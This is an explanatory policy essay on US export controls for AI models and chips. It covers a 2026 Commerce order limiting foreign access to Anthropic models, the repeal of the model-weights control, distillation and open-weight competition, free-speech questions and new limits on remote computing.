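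Commerce's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since handing over weights probably is a release. But Rozenshtein pointed out that these employees were among the people the company needed to fix the problem. The case looks weak for ordinary users. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

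### Congress, Kessler and the lawsuit

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 sets out for emerging technologies, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

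At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July, reported by S&P Global (2026), Kessler said there had been no interagency review and maintained that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. That may be right about such letters in general, but it does not settle whether Commerce could skip the separate process in section 4817 while relying on that section. Asked about Amazon's warning, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

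Kessler also presented the order as a step toward government-wide standards for reviewing new models. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a Democratic member asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat makes the scheme voluntary only in a formal sense. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request.

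Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that had built its litigation software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under ECRA and asked the court to cancel it. Legion's law firm reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful or whether giving someone access to a model is an export.

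### The order compared with 4E091

ECCN 4E091 was still on the control list when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The Harvard essay assumed that BIS had rescinded it and concluded that Commerce was unlikely to rely on it. The conclusion still holds, because the entry controls model weights and could not have stopped anyone from using Fable 5 over the internet.

| | ECCN 4E091 | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
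| What needed a licence | Transferring the weights | Any foreign access, including sending a prompt |
| Which models | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with some exemptions | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| A company in Paris | No licence, if it stored the weights securely | Licence |
| An American lab's foreign employees | Mostly exempt | Licence, until the partial relief of 26 June |
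| How developers learned of it | Published rule | Private letter to one company |

A developer could predict from its training compute whether 4E091 would apply, but nobody outside the government could have predicted the June order in that way. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first, but Commerce published no measure of that level. The order did have one advantage over a compute threshold, because it responded to what a model could do. Jamil Jaffer had asked for roughly this in 2024, though the order stated no test.

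### The repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the AI Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The new rule's main purpose was to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that it was formalising the rescission announced in May 2025.

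According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept two provisions in its repeal: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips. But it deleted 4E091, the entry for model weights, and did not replace it. As in May 2024, an American developer could send closed weights to an ordinary company in Shanghai without a licence, unless Commerce had already sent that developer a letter requiring one.

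## Controlling models compared with controlling chips

The November 2026 rule that deleted the entry for model weights also tightened the limits on chips. In 2024 Peter Harrell doubted that anyone could turn models into a chokepoint. Chips work much better as a chokepoint, though some still get past the controls.

### Counting chips and copying files

| | Advanced AI chips | Closed model weights |
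|---|---|---|
| Can officials count them? | Yes, as physical units with a known performance | No, since a file can have any number of copies |
| Cost of one more | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing |
| Suppliers | Nvidia designs most, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all | Several American labs, with Chinese rivals close behind |
| Signs of a violation | Shipments, invoices, large data centres | Network traffic that only the developer can see |
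| Useful life | Several years | Often less than a year |

Transfers of weights are hard to detect because the file is easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. A developer can cap how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights, but a government has no independent way of noticing a leak. A large cluster of chips is easier to detect, since 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common training chip since 2023, take many lorries to deliver and draw roughly 30 megawatts.

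Leaked weights lose much of their value within a year or so, while smuggled chips can train new models for several years. The shorter useful life of weights limits the harm from a leak, but it also makes rules on them outdated sooner, as happened with the 10^26 threshold.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that controls at the right chokepoints raise China's costs and delay its best models, which gives the United States time to build up allied supply. Its list of chokepoints starts with chips, the networks that link them and advanced memory, but it also includes "model know-how", so some supporters of chip controls want to control more than hardware.

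### What a licence for weights could add

The main argument for controlling weights is that chip limits lose much of their value without it. Gradient Flow's *Navigating Washington's New Frontier on AI Controls* points out that anyone who has the weights no longer needs to train the model from scratch. Training the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, which needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would keep 20,000 H100s busy for about six months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Running the finished model takes about 16 H100s, enough to hold a terabyte of weights in memory. Serving millions of users would take far more, but a small team looking for software flaws would not need that many.

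A licence can also carry conditions. The January 2025 rule would have made secure storage a condition of its main exception, with penalties for companies that broke the terms.

One objection is that closed developers seldom hand over their weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what normally crosses the border as only "access to capability". Supporters of a licence can reply that a company's practice may change when it needs money or a foreign partner, and that some developers will want copies in data centres abroad, where a licence can require good security. This reply is fair, but it also supports a different law. Export rules do not govern how an American company stores weights at home, where most of them are. A security requirement on developers would cover weights stored both at home and abroad.

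A licence requirement alone also would not prevent theft, since thieves don't apply for licences. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and judged that developers could not yet protect them from the most capable states. Storage conditions would make some of these attacks harder. Export law would also have had some force after a theft through General Prohibition 10, which National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes as a ban on doing essentially anything with an item that has been part of a violation. With 4E091 in force, a cloud company in Singapore that knowingly hosted stolen weights would have risked American penalties. That risk would worry a company with American customers or suppliers, but would do little to deter a Chinese intelligence service.

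Distillation is harder for a weights control to prevent, because it requires only access to the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting, by its own figures, more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 20 trillion in the example above. Answers on that scale can teach an existing model new skills, but they cannot replace the bulk of its training. The distiller still needs a good model of its own and the chips to train it, so a copy of the weights remains worth much more. Still, no licence for weights would have stopped these accounts. Either the developer has to find and block them, or the government has to control access itself, as it bluntly did in June 2026.

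### Open models and the size of the lead

Rivals can also download open models, and these have become very good. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) places K3 within one generation of the American frontier. Before K3's release, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, had put the gap between the best open and closed models at about 15 per cent. By 3 December, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

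The best open models are now probably only months behind the best closed ones, although benchmark rankings can overstate the ability of a model that its developer has tuned for them. A control on closed weights can protect no more than that lead. A few months may still be useful when a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, since defenders can use the time to fix their software, but they are much less useful if the aim is to keep China permanently behind.

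The 2025 rule's exemption for open weights drew criticism. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a gap that left most open development outside the controls. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the exemption gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to develop open models, because a foreign developer that trained a model on controlled American chips could free its weights from American control by publishing them.

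Controlling open models directly would be harder still. According to an article in Just Security, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would defeat the purpose of releasing it. The Trump administration took a similar position at first. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, suggested that it opposed export controls on open models, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

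Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Commerce has few such points to choose from. It could require a licence before an American developer publishes a model, but the best open models now come from China, where such a rule would not apply. It could also restrict what goes into a model. Anthropic favours this approach, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), and wants tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying of models, along with mandatory safety tests for the most powerful ones. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from weaker open competitors, which is a reason to check its argument. Finally, Commerce could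 regulate the companies that host open models for others. Few users own the 35 or so H100s needed just to load Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, so many will depend on such hosts.

The choice became a practical one in July 2026. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against the idea. Putting a company on the Entity List would be an odd way to restrict its models, because a listing does not by itself stop anyone from downloading them.

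Uren also reports that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open models. Such restrictions could shrink the supply of free models near the frontier even if the US imposed none.

### Free speech and licences for weights

Controlling model weights raises a constitutional question that controlling chips does not. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, so the government could not require a licence to publish it under those rules.

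Commentators disagree about whether weights deserve the same protection. Alan Rozenshtein, who retold the case in Lawfare in 2024, thinks weights differ from source code because programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, while nobody can read an idea from a trillion numbers. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression with a clear claim to count as "pure speech", and that courts should apply their strictest test to laws that restrict them.

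In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the answer is unclear but that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. When a government licenses speech, courts have generally required clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. ECRA fits these requirements badly because it exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review of federal agencies. The presumption of denial in 4E091 would also have been hard to defend as applied to speech. But 4E091 covered only closed weights, which a company sends privately to a chosen recipient, and Rozenshtein's view seems stronger there. A rule against publishing weights would be much closer to the restriction Bernstein faced.

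### How well chip controls have held

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia made a version of the H100 with slower links, the H800, for Chinese customers. A year later, BIS restricted the H800 too. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023 and notes that BIS had to remind exporters in May 2026 that the announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule had not suspended it.

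Chip smuggling into China has been substantial. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in about 140,000 AI chips in 2024, though they thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) names Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. A headline in The Information linked a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Smugglers evade chip controls, but researchers can at least estimate the scale, while no comparable estimate exists for model weights.

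The government itself has also loosened the controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in computing speed and has more memory, and began deciding case by case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including a cap on exported computing power at half of what American customers receive. This cap is generous, so the effect depends almost entirely on how many licences BIS grants.

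Critics think the whole approach has failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that they did not stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive models and that better algorithms increasingly replace raw computing power. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip that the first version of the controls had allowed. The argument about algorithms is stronger. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic agrees that they have contributed most to recent progress, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

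An essay in Lawfare calls the chip controls a "cautionary tale". It reports that Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent to about 61 per cent of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' queries to many different models. This figure overstates their share of the whole market, since large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the rise is still striking. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims. A more moderate critic in Just Security accepts that controls may gain time but denies that they can decide who leads in AI.

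FDD claims little more than that the controls delay Chinese developers, so part of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. The evidence fits a delay fairly well, but it does not fit the hope of keeping those developers away from the frontier.

### The November 2026 limits on remote computing

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in a third country. BIS had acknowledged this gap in 2023, according to the National Law Review article. The AI Diffusion Rule closed part of the gap with the red flag for cloud providers, but when BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, the gap reopened for 18 months.

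The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chips instead of models. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS decides these applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

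"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Perkins Coie used the same conversion for the AI Diffusion Rule, equating 790 million TPP with about 50,000 chips.

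This is a low limit for training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, would have been almost three times the limit. A customer might try to rent just under the limit in several places, so the rule adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share work and data as one system. The rule does not obviously cover a customer who rents from unconnected providers and uses each for a separate job, such as running a finished model.

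The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the ENFORCE Act in 2024, welcomed the rule as an important step. Although BIS issued the rule, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

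The chip rule applies to hardware, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to train its own models abroad, to train on answers distilled from an American model, or to run a downloaded open model for millions of customers. A weights control could not limit these activities. The chip rule also doesn't require anyone to measure a model's training compute or decide whether the model is dangerous. But it doesn't stop an American developer from giving a finished model to a Chinese company, which could run it on a few dozen chips or on Chinese hardware. A weights control would cover that transfer, and would also apply to buyers with no connection to China.

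The new requirement depends on someone exporting chips or transferring them abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS act against a Chinese company that rents such chips in Virginia. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill extends to foreigners' remote use of any item subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January, and there is no sign that the Senate has done so. The bill could also give Commerce a stronger legal basis for controlling access to hosted models. Mayer Brown warned after the June order that if BIS already believed it had such power, it could extend its controls to a wide range of cloud services that export law had never covered.
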